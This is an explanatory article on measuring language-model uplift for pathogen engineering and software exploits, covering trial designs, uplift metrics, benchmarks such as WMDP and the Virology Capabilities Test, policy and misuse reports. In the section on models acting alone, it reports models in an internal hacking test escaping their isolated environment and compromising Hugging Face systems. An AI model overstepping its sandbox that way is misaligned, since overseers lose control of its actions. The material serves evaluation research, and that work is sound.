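# Testing whether language models give expert-level help with pathogens and software exploits

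## What uplift means and how it is measured

Large language models are AI systems that write text and computer code in response to requests in ordinary language. They learn from very large collections of text, including much published work on biology and computer security. A lot of that knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it helps people make vaccines and fix software but would also help people who want to do damage. The companies that build the most capable models therefore test them for dangerous skills, as do governments, including Britain's through the AI Security Institute (AISI). They test most closely for the ability to engineer pathogens and develop software exploits.

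Testers want to measure uplift, which is how much better a person performs a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. They are often interested in novices, people with little or no training in the domain.

In software, a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is working code that uses the flaw to make the software do something it should not allow. In biology, a wet lab is a laboratory where people handle real biological material, while an in silico task takes place entirely on a computer or on paper. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people gain by doing the work and seldom write down, such as knowing by touch when dough has been kneaded enough. Laboratory work requires a lot of tacit knowledge, which is why Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a report on a laboratory trial,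 treats it as uncertain whether high scores on written biology tests carry over to practical work in the lab.

### Why a dangerous answer does not establish uplift

If a model gives a tester a correct, detailed answer about how to do something harmful, its safeguards have let through something the developer probably wanted to block. That does not establish whether anyone is now more able to do the harmful thing. The same answer may be on the first page of a web search. The person may be unable to tell it from a wrong one or to carry it out. The obstacle may instead have been a lack of money, materials or manual skill. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* acknowledged in 2024 that access to information is not enough, by itself, to create a biological threat.

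Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define uplift as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already make possible. They criticize much existing testing for stopping once a model produces harmful text, without checking what a motivated person could have done with a search engine.

A model can give expert-level instruction and still fall short of a study's bar for material uplift. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had people with little training write plans on paper in four weapons domains, with or without an unreleased model. Raters found expert-level instruction from the model in all four domains, but material uplift only in the radiological one. To count as material, a gain had to appear both when people planned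 from scratch with the model and when they revised an older plan with it. This is a demanding bar, so a domain that missed it may still have had some uplift.

If uplift is a comparison, its size depends on the baseline. In a trial, the baseline is the control arm, the participants who work without the model. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who run such trials, one of whom remarked that a control is "always relative to something". Internet access is a baseline that changes over time. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, points out that search engines now have AI built in, so people in an internet-only group may get some AI help without asking for it.

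Researchers could instead let the control arm use last year's chatbots, since real people have them. This is reasonable, but the comparison then measures what the new model adds to the old ones. A series of such comparisons might show a small gain each time while the total gain since the first model became very large. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem.

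Organisations also use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, use it for any gain in human performance from AI, while AISI uses it for help to people with harmful aims. OpenAI seldom uses the word, and when it does, it means the change in a model's own performance from one version to the next. "Uplift" also implies an improvement, although a model that is confidently wrong could leave people worse off than a search engine would. A claim such as "the model gives uplift in biology" omits almost all the details that the same guidelines suggest for any claim about uplift: which people were affected, what kind of access they had, which outcome changed and by how much, compared with what, and over what period.

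### The ratio and the difference

Two formulas turn the comparison into a number:

ratio = success rate with the model ÷ success rate without it

difference = success rate with the model − success rate without it

A harmless, invented example is the task of getting a stopped mechanical watch to run again in one afternoon, with a set of tools and an internet connection. Among people who have never opened a watch, 4% succeed without a language model and 8% succeed with one. Among hobbyists who have taken a few apart, the figures are 40% and 80%. The ratio is 2 for both groups, but the difference is 4 percentage points for the beginners and 40 for the hobbyists. In a thousand attempts by each group, the model therefore accounts for 40 extra running watches among the beginners and 400 among the hobbyists.

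A headline that the model "doubles success" would be true of both groups but would leave out most of what matters. The difference in percentage points can also mislead, because it makes a change from 4% to 8% look negligible. That change matters if a single success would be a catastrophe and many people might try.

The ratio also has a ceiling, because no success rate can pass 100%. Hobbyists who start at 40% can never show a ratio above 2.5, however good the model is. Vaccaro and colleagues, who prefer the ratio, give 5 as an example threshold for the smallest effect that a safety study should be designed to catch. A group that already succeeds more than a fifth of the time could not reach it. Gupta and colleagues use a difference instead, and require the gain to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale's range. The hobbyists' gain of 40 points would meet that size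 requirement, but the beginners' gain of 4 points would not.

Relative and absolute uplift can also differ for real actors. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that states may get less relative uplift because their baseline is already high, but that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when combined with specialist staff and advanced equipment. It recommends separate figures for each group of users, which seems right because an average across beginners and hobbyists would not describe either group accurately.

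When nobody in the control arm succeeds, the ratio requires division by zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the result as infinite and as a sign of a new capability that calls for the closest scrutiny. That makes sense if the true success rate without the model is zero, but a small control arm can have no successes even when the true rate is higher. If ten people each have a 5% chance of success, all ten will fail about 60% of the time, and a single success in the other arm would then make the ratio infinite. The difference in success rates stays finite, although with ten people per arm it is not very informative either.

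Published results often give an odds ratio, which is easy to mistake for the plain ratio. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the odds ratio is the odds with the model divided by the odds without it. It is about 2.1 for the beginners, close to the plain ratio, and 6 for the hobbyists. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is a plain ratio of roughly 3.4 and a difference of some 12 percentage points. The size of an improvement is hard to judge from an odds ratio without the underlying rates. For example, *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington research institute CSIS, quotes an odds ratio of 4.7 from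 a study of written laboratory protocols. That ratio would fit a rise from 1% to 4.5% or from 50% to 82%.

All of these figures assume a definition of success. A beginner who opens the watch, finds the fault and then loses a spring has failed, but still got further than one who never removed the back. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls uplift poorly defined and argues for measuring it at several key points in a task, rather than giving one verdict on whether it occurred.

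### Three questions that people run together

Uplift alone does not show whether a novice reaches expert level with the model. The beginners in the watch example doubled their success rate but still fell far short of the unaided hobbyists, let alone a watchmaker. Researchers also need an expert baseline, which is the score of trained specialists on the same tasks under stated rules.

Expert uplift is the extent to which a model lets experts do more than they otherwise could, and it may well differ from novice uplift. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, contends that experts will extract a model's abilities before novices do, so expert uplift is an earlier sign of danger than novice uplift. It adds that past attackers were not novices, and that a model seems well suited to filling the specific gaps left by partial training. The argument is plausible,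 but there is little evidence to test it on. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) lists the developer Anthropic as the only organisation now running expert uplift trials in biology, and notes that the trials follow no common standard and that outsiders cannot replicate them. Experts also vary a great deal, which makes two small groups of them hard to compare. The Forum essay suggests having each expert do matched tasks with and without the model, then comparing that expert's two sets of results.

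The word "uplift" fits less well when a model does the task alone, because the model isn't helping a person. This is a practical concern for software, where the whole job can be done on a computer. CSIS cites OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that models in an internal hacking test had got out of their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. In biology, a model can answer questions and draft designs alone, but a person or machine still has to handle the material.

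### Four groups and what each comparison shows

An ideal study has four groups do the same tasks: novices without the model, novices with it, experts without it, and the model alone. Comparing any two groups isolates a different effect.

| Comparison | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Novices with the model and novices without it | Novice uplift |
| Novices with the model and experts without it | Whether the model brings a novice to expert level |
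| The model alone and experts without it | Whether the task still needs a trained person |
| The model alone and novices with it | Whether the person adds anything, or gets in the way |
| Novices without the model and experts without it | Whether the task demands expertise in the first place |

The comparison in the last row is easy to forget. If novices with a search engine already match the experts, the task does not measure expertise, and a high model score on it is no cause for alarm. The table also does not show whether the model helps experts outperform other experts, which would require a fifth group of experts with the model.

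Vaccaro and colleagues want every study to include a model-alone group because it reveals when people just copy the model's answer. They propose a second ratio for this, called synergy, which is the score of person and model together divided by the higher of their separate scores. A synergy above 1 means the pair does better than either does alone. Zhang and colleagues' study is unusual in having all four groups. On one set of questions about human pathogens, novices scored 10% without models and 41% with them, while experts scored 31% and the models alone averaged 41%. Uplift there is about a factor of four, and synergy is almost exactly 1.

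Results depend on the test conditions even when a study has a full set of comparison groups. The experts in that study had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no help from colleagues, so "expert level" means the level experts reached under those conditions. Measured uplift also depends on the novices' skill with chatbots. An expert at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a person who has never used such tools will probably show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning them.

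### The main instruments

Testers rarely have all four groups, and each of their usual methods fills in only part of the table. Question sets put written problems to a model and compare its score with an expert baseline. Agent tasks give the model tools, such as a command line, and a goal that takes many steps to reach. Both measure the model without a user. In a human trial, researchers assign people, usually at random, to work with or without the model. Of the usual methods, only this one measures uplift directly, but it is slow and expensive, and each new model requires new participants. Anthropic has argued that its models' quiz results are not enough to judge the risk, even where they exceed those of scientists answering within their own speciality, and that evaluations need real people in settings close to the feared scenario.

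The remaining method is red-teaming, in which developers hire specialists to try to get dangerous help from a model. A skilled red-teamer can find problems that no question set covers, and one clear example proves that a model can give a particular kind of help. But usually no one attempts the same task without the model, so the exercise cannot show how much the model's help improved the result.

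## Why pathogens and software exploits were chosen

Testers concentrate on pathogens and software exploits, rather than other harmful skills such as forging documents or picking locks, because the two domains share four features. An attack could do harm on a very large scale. Few people have the expertise to carry one out, so a model that supplied it could create many more capable attackers. People outside governments can get the materials or reach the targets. The knowledge also overlaps heavily with legitimate work, so developers cannot simply remove it from their models. Nuclear and chemical weapons have some of these features, but each falls short on at least one.

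### Scale, skill, access and legitimate use

A biological attack could cause harm on a large scale because pathogens reproduce. *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, a review of automated research, points out that small quantities limit the harm from most chemical accidents but may not limit the harm from an organism, which can copy itself. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, put the death toll of the 1918 influenza pandemic at 50 million or more.

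Software is also easy to copy. A flaw in a popular program is present on every computer that runs it, and one exploit may work on most of them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an association of leading AI developers, gives two self-spreading programs, the Morris Worm of 1988 and NotPetya of 2017, as precedents for catastrophic attacks. Such attacks have mostly destroyed data, cost money and disrupted services, so scale is a weaker reason for choosing exploits than for choosing pathogens, although an attack on a power grid could kill people. Nuclear weapons meet the test of scale. A chemical weapon can kill many people, but it doesn't pass from one victim to the next, so an attacker has to make and deliver enough for everyone harmed.

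Expertise is scarce in both domains. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel et al., 2024) cites estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and materials for a biological attack. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) notes that finding a flaw in a high-value software target and writing the exploit takes considerable skill and sometimes years. But scarce expertise is a reason to test models only if expertise is what would-be attackers lack. Expertise is mostly not the obstacle to building nuclear weapons. According to Lewis and colleagues, only large, state-like actors could build one even with perfect knowledge, whereas a single person could exploit a flaw in a banking program. Biology lies somewhere in between, because an attacker would also need money, time, equipment and tacit knowledge.

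Access follows a similar order. A hacker needs a computer, and many targets are already connected to the internet. A biological attacker needs a laboratory and supplies, some of which governments control, but thousands of ordinary research groups use much the same equipment. Fissile material is far harder to obtain. Chemical weapons are less clear-cut. Li and colleagues note that an attacker could not rely on the large chemical suppliers and would probably have to work outside a regulated laboratory, which makes conditions much harder to control.

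Developers need to measure these skills carefully because the skills also have legitimate uses. Defenders have to find software flaws to repair them, and attackers use the same skill to exploit them. In biology, Lewis and colleagues see no clear line between information that could only do harm and information that is safe to share. Developers could block a skill with no good use at the first sign of it, but here they need to know when a model has become dangerous enough to justify restrictions that will also inconvenience doctors, researchers and security staff. This reason applies to chemistry too, which also has a large legitimate industry. Chemical weapons rank lower mainly on scale and access, and the difference is one of degree. Li and colleagues include chemistry in their question set, and most policies group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons into one category,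 CBRN.

### The stages of an attack

Test designers usually start from a threat model, a written account of who might attack, what steps they would take, and where a language model could help. Li and colleagues based WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions, on one chain of steps for each domain.

The biological chain begins with ideation, in which someone plans an attack. The attacker then goes through a loop of design, build, test and learn, in which they decide what to make, make it, measure its properties and use the results to revise the design. Release comes after the loop. The cyber chain begins with reconnaissance, in which the attacker gathers information about a target. In weaponization, the attacker finds a vulnerability and writes an exploit for it, and in exploitation, they launch that exploit against the target. Post-exploitation covers what the attacker does once inside,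 which is mostly keeping control without being noticed.

Li and colleagues say that weaponization is often the hardest part of a cyberattack, and their cyber questions focus on it. They add that once someone has turned an exploit into a ready-made tool, much less skilled people can use it. A model that helped only a few experts with weaponization could therefore increase what many novices can do.

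In biology, scarce skill seems to matter most in building and testing, where people have to handle living material. Peppin and colleagues call the barriers at these stages "formidable" and mention equipment, materials and a deep understanding of laboratory procedure. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientifically trained members, yet its attempts at biological weapons in the early 1990s failed. A written procedure doesn't transfer skill the way a packaged exploit does, because each new group has to get the procedure to work itself.

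Lewis and colleagues argue that, in general, when a project needs several pieces of knowledge, the piece that is hardest to discover is the most hazardous to supply. That piece may be tacit knowledge of a technique. This is a good reason to aim tests at the bottlenecks, though these differ between attackers. The Frontier Model Forum warns that bottlenecks may occur at any stage of a cyberattack, so a test that covers only exploit writing could miss a model that is unusually good at another stage, such as reconnaissance.

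### What testers can observe

A cyberattack can take place entirely inside computers, so testers can build an isolated copy of a target, give a model the tools a hacker would use and let it attempt every step of the attack. A program can then check whether the attack worked, for instance by looking for a secret string that only a successful intruder could have read. Testers don't have to judge how dangerous the model's text looks, and they can repeat the test hundreds of times.

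A biological attack requires physical work, materials and time. No responsible tester would let anyone complete one, and even a harmless substitute can take weeks of laboratory work. Biology tests therefore measure parts of the process, such as finding the error in a written procedure. They also use proxy questions, which cover closely related knowledge so that nobody has to write down the dangerous knowledge itself.

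This makes low scores easier to interpret than high ones. Li and colleagues argue that a model that scores low on their questions probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one that scores high may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a working sequence of steps. A successful exploit in a cyber test is more direct evidence because the model has carried out the attack itself. The result can still mislead if the copied target lacks the defences and staff that protect a real one.

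The contrast between the domains may weaken. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes a possible near future in which AI agents (models that use tools over many steps) coordinate biological design software and send work to automated laboratories. People would then do less of the hands-on work in biology, and it would be harder to treat a model's performance at a computer as separate from what happens in the laboratory.

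### How the two domains entered policy

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which listed the ability to give instructions for building bioweapons as an example of an early dangerous capability. In October the Biden Administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general model that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, even if its developer had added safeguards. Its examples included "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and enabling powerful cyber operations by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. The order also directed the Commerce Department to start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, with cybersecurity and biosecurity as the named examples. A separate instruction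 to the Department of Energy covered nuclear, chemical and biological threats.

Other companies adopted similar categories. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 tracked cybersecurity and CBRN threats alongside persuasion and model autonomy, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 included biosecurity and cybersecurity. These commitments remained in place after President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. By February 2026, every member of the Frontier Model Forum had published a framework that treated advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

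European and Californian rules followed in 2025. *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes the Code of Practice published that July as a voluntary tool that helps developers show they comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four risks that developers must always assess under the code's safety chapter: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

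*California SB 53* (2025), which took its final form in September 2025, treats the two domains differently. It defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of damage. To count, the model must give "expert-level assistance" with creating or releasing CBRN weapons, or, in the case of cyberattacks, act with no meaningful human oversight. Biden's order had drawn nearly the same distinction between help for non-experts with CBRN weapons and automation of cyberattacks. The Californian wording fits what models can do in each domain, but its cyber clause excludes a model that makes human hackers much more effective while they keep control of it. Company frameworks cover this better, because they typically include help to unskilled hackers as well as fully automated attacks.

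The most recent federal order, Executive Order 14409, is about cyber. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for US legislators. The order calls for a classified benchmarking process to decide whether a model's cyber capabilities qualify it for special attention. Developers may then volunteer to give the government up to 30 days to examine the model before they release it to other trusted partners. None of the tasks the briefing lists concerns biology. The briefing also mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, which suggests that officials do not rely on voluntary measures alone.

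### Evidence of real misuse

Real misuse of language models is better documented for cyberattacks than for pathogens. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people making a handful of decisions in each intrusion. Its output sometimes listed stolen passwords that did not work, or described public information as a secret discovery.

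The campaign is good evidence that capable attackers will hand much of an operation to a model, but weaker evidence about uplift. The account comes from the company whose model the attackers used, and without a control arm, nobody can say how many of the break-ins the same group would have managed unaided. It is also limited evidence about novices, because a state-sponsored group presumably had skilled staff. The gain may have been mainly in speed and labour.

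For biology, the evidence developers cite comes from tests and expert judgement. The Frontier Model Forum's paper on biological tools describes how agents might help an attacker but gives no case where one has. Biological attacks of any kind are rare. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, a Swiss study from 2018, reports the view that the only large-scale misuse of research by then was the 2001 mailing of anthrax letters in the United States. The lack of cases is some comfort, but less than it would be in cyber, where attacks happen every day and AI companies can watch part of the activity on their own servers. A biological project would be slow and mostly out of the company's sight, and the first clear case could be a disaster.

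### Whether information is the main obstacle

Peppin and colleagues think the role of information is worth studying, but object that a biological attack requires more than access to information. Information helps at an early stage, but later stages require training, equipment and materials, so even a large improvement in access to information might barely change the chance of an attack. The early studies they reviewed gave little sign of such an improvement in access. Two studies, by RAND and OpenAI, compared a model with the internet and found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" but published too little detail to judge it.

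Earlier forecasts about biotechnology also give reason for caution. The 2014 paper *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* treats it as a myth that the growth of do-it-yourself biology would give terrorists usable tools. It also quotes a 2008 prediction that practically anybody would be able to create novel organisms in a garage.

Defenders of testing can reply that a model offers more than a search engine because it can respond to the particular thing that went wrong, while a web page gives every reader the same text. Lewis and colleagues point out that information can substitute for other resources, which makes it especially valuable to attackers who lack them. If a model could make up for some of an attacker's missing training, then lack of skill would be partly a lack of information. Whether models can do this in laboratory work is an empirical question, and Active Site's trial did not find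 that they significantly raised the share of novices who completed its full set of tasks.

The evidence in Peppin and colleagues' review also predates the models of 2025 and 2026. A California State Senate press release quotes an expert working group's conclusion that evidence of models contributing to CBRN risks "for novices" had grown between March 2025 and the group's final report. That conclusion relied partly on companies' own tests, so it does not establish what would happen in a laboratory.

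Their objection is strongest against people who infer a high risk of attack directly from a model's high quiz score. It is a much weaker argument against testing biology at all, and they don't use it that way. They recommend studying the whole chain of steps leading to an attack, including materials and laboratory skill, and paying more attention to models built specifically for biology.

### Whether cyber tests ignore attackers

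The corresponding complaint in cyber is that tests measure what a model can do and ignore what attackers would want from it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, start from the usual steps of a risk assessment, which are to identify a hazard and estimate how often it will occur and how bad it will be. A capability test identifies a hazard and gives only part of the estimate of how bad it will be. Attackers will adopt a model if it cuts their costs, lets them attack many more targets, requires little skill or helps them avoid detection. The harm depends on who the attackers are, whether the method is new, and how many more people can now use it.

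The main example is fraudulent email. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in reports in 2023, even though ChatGPT had appeared in late 2022 and language models write such email fluently and cheaply. Another group that tracks these attacks recorded a sudden fall that year, which it linked to the closure of a service that gave away free web addresses. Writing the email was probably not what limited the fraudsters. Some may prefer clumsy messages, because only the most gullible people reply to them.

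Lukošiūtė and Swanda then tested three models on 100 requests for the kind of everyday technical help an attacker might want. The models complied with at least nine in ten, and their rates of correct answers ranged from 33 to 55 percent. Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk moderate because the help sped up known techniques for people who already had some training but did not let novices carry out whole attacks.

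They also give the best argument against their own position, which is that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become dangerous, so broad testing serves as an early warning, even for abilities no attacker has yet found worthwhile. They accept that any framework will miss things, but reply that researchers have limited time and must set priorities.

The espionage campaign, which Anthropic made public about nine months after Lukošiūtė and Swanda's paper appeared, supports both sides. It fits their account of adoption because the attackers used the model to automate labour across many targets, the kind of automation the two had warned would raise the risk. It also favours broad testing, because within a year models had gone from acting alone over many steps in benchmarks to doing so in real attacks. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's most practical suggestion is to publish costs along with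 success rates. They cite an analysis by METR, which evaluates AI models, in which AI did tasks at about a thirtieth of the cost of human labour. At that price, attacks that were once unprofitable could become worth attempting.

### Novices, experts and states

Most biology trials recruit novices, and companies' cyber thresholds also focus on unskilled attackers. Critics think this is the wrong group to worry about. They often cite *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), in which Sandberg and Nelson built a simple mathematical model to compare the danger from many weak actors with that from a few powerful ones.

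In their model, an actor has to succeed at every step of a chain. The chance of success at each step follows an S-shaped curve: it is close to zero for weak actors, rises steeply in the middle and levels off near certainty for strong ones. Power follows a distribution with very many weak actors and very few strong ones. If the steps are independent and equally hard, then

expected successes = number of actors × (chance of success at one step)^(number of steps)

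An invented example with clocks illustrates the idea, though it is much cruder than their model. Suppose 10,000 amateurs and 10 master clockmakers each try to build a clock from raw metal in five steps. An amateur has a 10% chance of completing each step, and a master has a 90% chance. On average, the amateurs together produce 0.1 clocks and the masters about 6. If a kit removes three of the steps, the masters' output rises only to about 8 while the amateurs' rises to 100, so any given clock was probably made by an amateur.

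*Who Should We Fear More* reaches the same two-part conclusion about biology. If an event occurred, the likely perpetrator would be "highly powered", but weaker actors can quickly overtake stronger ones as the number of necessary steps falls. In a reply, Montague (2023) describes the paper as showing that weak actors pose most of the danger, nearly the reverse of how critics use it. Both readings have some basis because the answer depends on how many steps remain. "Power" in the model also covers more than expertise, so the result better supports worrying about states and well-funded groups than about individual scientists.

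When some steps are harder than others, the hardest one limits an actor most. Suppose each of the 10,000 amateur clockmakers has a 90% chance of completing each of four steps but only a 1% chance of completing the fifth. Together they produce about 66 clocks. Perfect help with the four easy steps raises that to 100, while help that lifts the fifth step from 1% to 10% raises it to about 656. A language model that helps modestly with the hardest part of a project may therefore add much more danger than one that explains the easy parts very well.

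History gives more reason to worry about experts and states. The US Justice Department attributed the anthrax letters to a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* describes Japan's use of plague in China during the Second World War and a long history of state weapons programmes that applied the most advanced science of their day. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni quotes a recent article in which Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, complain that the field is "overly focused" on a lone terrorist with a virus and neglects states and terrorist groups.

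The case for watching novices is that they could become more dangerous. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that bioterrorism has been rare and weak but attributes this mostly to the limits of technology. Its author thinks many people would be willing to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available, and that AI could make them so. In the clock example, a language model might be the kit that removes steps. That would be a good reason to watch novices closely even while experts remain the more likely attackers, because a rise in novices' success would be a sign that this was changing.

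Help for experts still has to be tested separately. The Frontier Model Forum's paper on biological tools distinguishes lower barriers for non-experts from a higher "ceiling of harm", meaning that a sophisticated group could make something worse than it could before. A trial with novices cannot detect the second effect. There is a similar gap in cyber, where the Forum acknowledges that company frameworks generally set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced groups, although these groups may be able to do the most damage. A group of this kind carried out the 2025 espionage campaign.

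## How expert-level biology questions are written and scored

Written questions are the quickest way to check whether a model has specialist knowledge. Test designers choose a stage of a threat model where skill seems scarce, and a specialist writes a question about it. Other specialists check the answer. Someone without training then tries to find it with a search engine, because a question that a web search can answer is a poor measure of what a model would add. Finally, working scientists take the test so that their scores can be compared with the model's. Some published tests skip some of these steps, and the choices made at each step affect what the final percentage means.

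### WMDP and the proxy principle

Much of this work starts from WMDP, a public question set that Li and colleagues released in 2024. The published version contains 3,668 questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and another version contains 4,157. Each question has four options. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions from threat models, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The project cost more than $200,000, or roughly $50 a question.

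Because the question set is public, Li and colleagues wrote proxy questions, each about a precursor, a neighbour or a component of the dangerous knowledge. Similarly, a restaurant could test, without revealing the recipe, whether a cook could reproduce its secret sauce. It could ask how to stop oil and vinegar from separating, which anyone making the sauce must learn first (a precursor). It could also ask about a similar sauce from a published cookbook (a neighbour), or about how one of the ingredients behaves when heated (a component).

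In WMDP, components suit the cyber questions because a writer can ask about each part of a cyberweapon separately. For chemistry, the writers asked about neighbours of hazardous knowledge, staying near the boundary between harmless and very sensitive questions, because a single topic can include both.

The method assumes that someone who knows the proxy material tends to know the rest. That is reasonable for a cook, who learns things in a certain order. A language model is trained on whatever text its developers collected, so it may answer questions well on related subjects and poorly on the subject itself, especially if the developers filtered that subject out.

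Li and colleagues also built WMDP to test "unlearning", a group of methods for removing knowledge from a model after training. They therefore favoured knowledge that is mainly useful for attack, since a model that had unlearned safety procedures would be worse for everyone.

Li and colleagues treat a low WMDP score as reassuring but don't take a high score as proof of danger, so the test was most useful when models did badly on it. Nearly every capable model now does well, so the test can't offer much reassurance about any of them. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives results for four open models, which scored 78% to 86% on the 1,273 biology questions, where guessing would give 25%, and 65% to 77% on the 408 chemistry questions.

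### From facts to troubleshooting

Later tests moved from facts to the problems scientists meet at work. LAB-Bench, an early example also from 2024, covered reading figures, searching the literature, using databases, working with DNA sequences and finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, mostly in multiple-choice form. Models have since come close to the maximum score on parts of it, and *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with a harder set of about 1,900 tasks.

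To write a troubleshooting question, an expert takes a working laboratory procedure and changes one detail, such as the temperature of a step, so that the experiment would clearly fail. The expert then describes the failed result, and the solver has to find the mistake that caused it. Some of the 125 procedures came from the experts' own unpublished work, which a model is unlikely to have read. Models tend to suggest several possible faults, so the instructions limit them to the most important one.

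Troubleshooting questions are meant to test tacit knowledge. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* explains that a scientist has to work out why a delicate experiment failed and what to do differently next time, which textbooks alone don't teach. Similarly, a bread recipe gives the time for the final rise, but it may not help a baker whose loaf rose well and then sank in the oven. An experienced baker would suspect that the dough had risen for too long. A question-writer could describe the sunken loaf and offer five statements about it, including "a shorter final rise might have prevented this", which is true, and "more yeast would have prevented this", which is false because extra yeast would have made the problem worse.

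A written question can test only the part of tacit knowledge that a specialist can put into words. It also includes details that the solver would otherwise have to notice. A question about a sunken loaf, for example, might mention that it rose well first, which a beginner at the oven might not have noticed or thought important. Good written answers are therefore weaker evidence of laboratory skill than the word "troubleshooting" suggests.

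### The virology and human pathogen tests

The best-known troubleshooting test in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) from SecureBio, a non-profit in Massachusetts. Its 322 questions cover practical laboratory work with viruses. According to Hindustan Times, about three dozen leading experts took portions of the test and averaged 22%, while the latest models in May 2026 scored between 55% and 61% on their own. The newspaper reports that those models match teams of the best human virologists.

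The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) is narrower, covering only laboratory work with pathogens that biosecurity experts selected because someone might use them as weapons. Experts scored 31% on this test in Zhang and colleagues' study.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results from both tests for 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, including the company's own model, Beam. The report also covers the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, on routine laboratory knowledge, and World-Class Biology, which requires short written answers to research problems. Reflection AI used only the 107 questions that need no images from a revised, 279-question version of the VCT.

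| Test | Questions used | Expert reference | Beam | Best of the 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 107 | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 31% | 61% | 61% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% |

All 13 models beat the expert reference on the human pathogen test. The lowest scored 48.3%, above the 41% average for 2025 models in Zhang and colleagues' study. Beam came first, but only one percentage point separated the top five. With 100 questions, a score of 61% has a margin of error of nearly 10 points either way, so the ranking at the top means very little. Beam's 30-point lead over the experts is much too large to be due to chance in the writers' choice of questions.

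### How "select every true statement" changes the score

Experts who get only a fifth or a third of the questions right may seem rather inexpert. Most of the explanation is in the scoring. In the virology, human pathogen and molecular biology tests, each question comes with four to ten statements, and the solver has to select all the true ones and none of the false ones. There is no partial credit:

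score = questions where the selected statements exactly match the answer key ÷ all questions

On a question with five statements, like the one about the sunken loaf, someone who guesses at random on each statement has a (1/2)^5, or 1 in 32, chance of getting all five right. The chance of guessing correctly on a four-option question like those in WMDP is 1 in 4. A solver who judges 80% of statements correctly would get all five right on about 33% of questions (0.8^5), if the errors are independent.

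| Statements per question | Coin-tossing | Right on 80% of statements | Right on 90% of statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.3% | 41% | 66% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 33% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 11% | 35% |

The same calculation can estimate accuracy per statement from a test score. If every question in the virology test had five statements, an expert score of 22% would correspond to judging about 74% of statements correctly, and a model score of 61% to about 91%. The model's score is nearly three times the experts' score, but the difference in accuracy per statement is proportionally smaller. That difference is still large, since the model would misjudge about 9% of statements and the experts about 26%.

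Real errors are not independent, because a baker who misdiagnoses the loaf will probably get several of the statements wrong. When errors cluster like this, the same number of wrong statements leaves more questions fully correct. In the extreme case, a solver who gets every statement right on 80% of questions and every statement wrong on the rest is right on 80% of statements and scores 80%, not the 33% expected if errors were independent. Converting question scores to statement accuracy therefore gives only a rough estimate.

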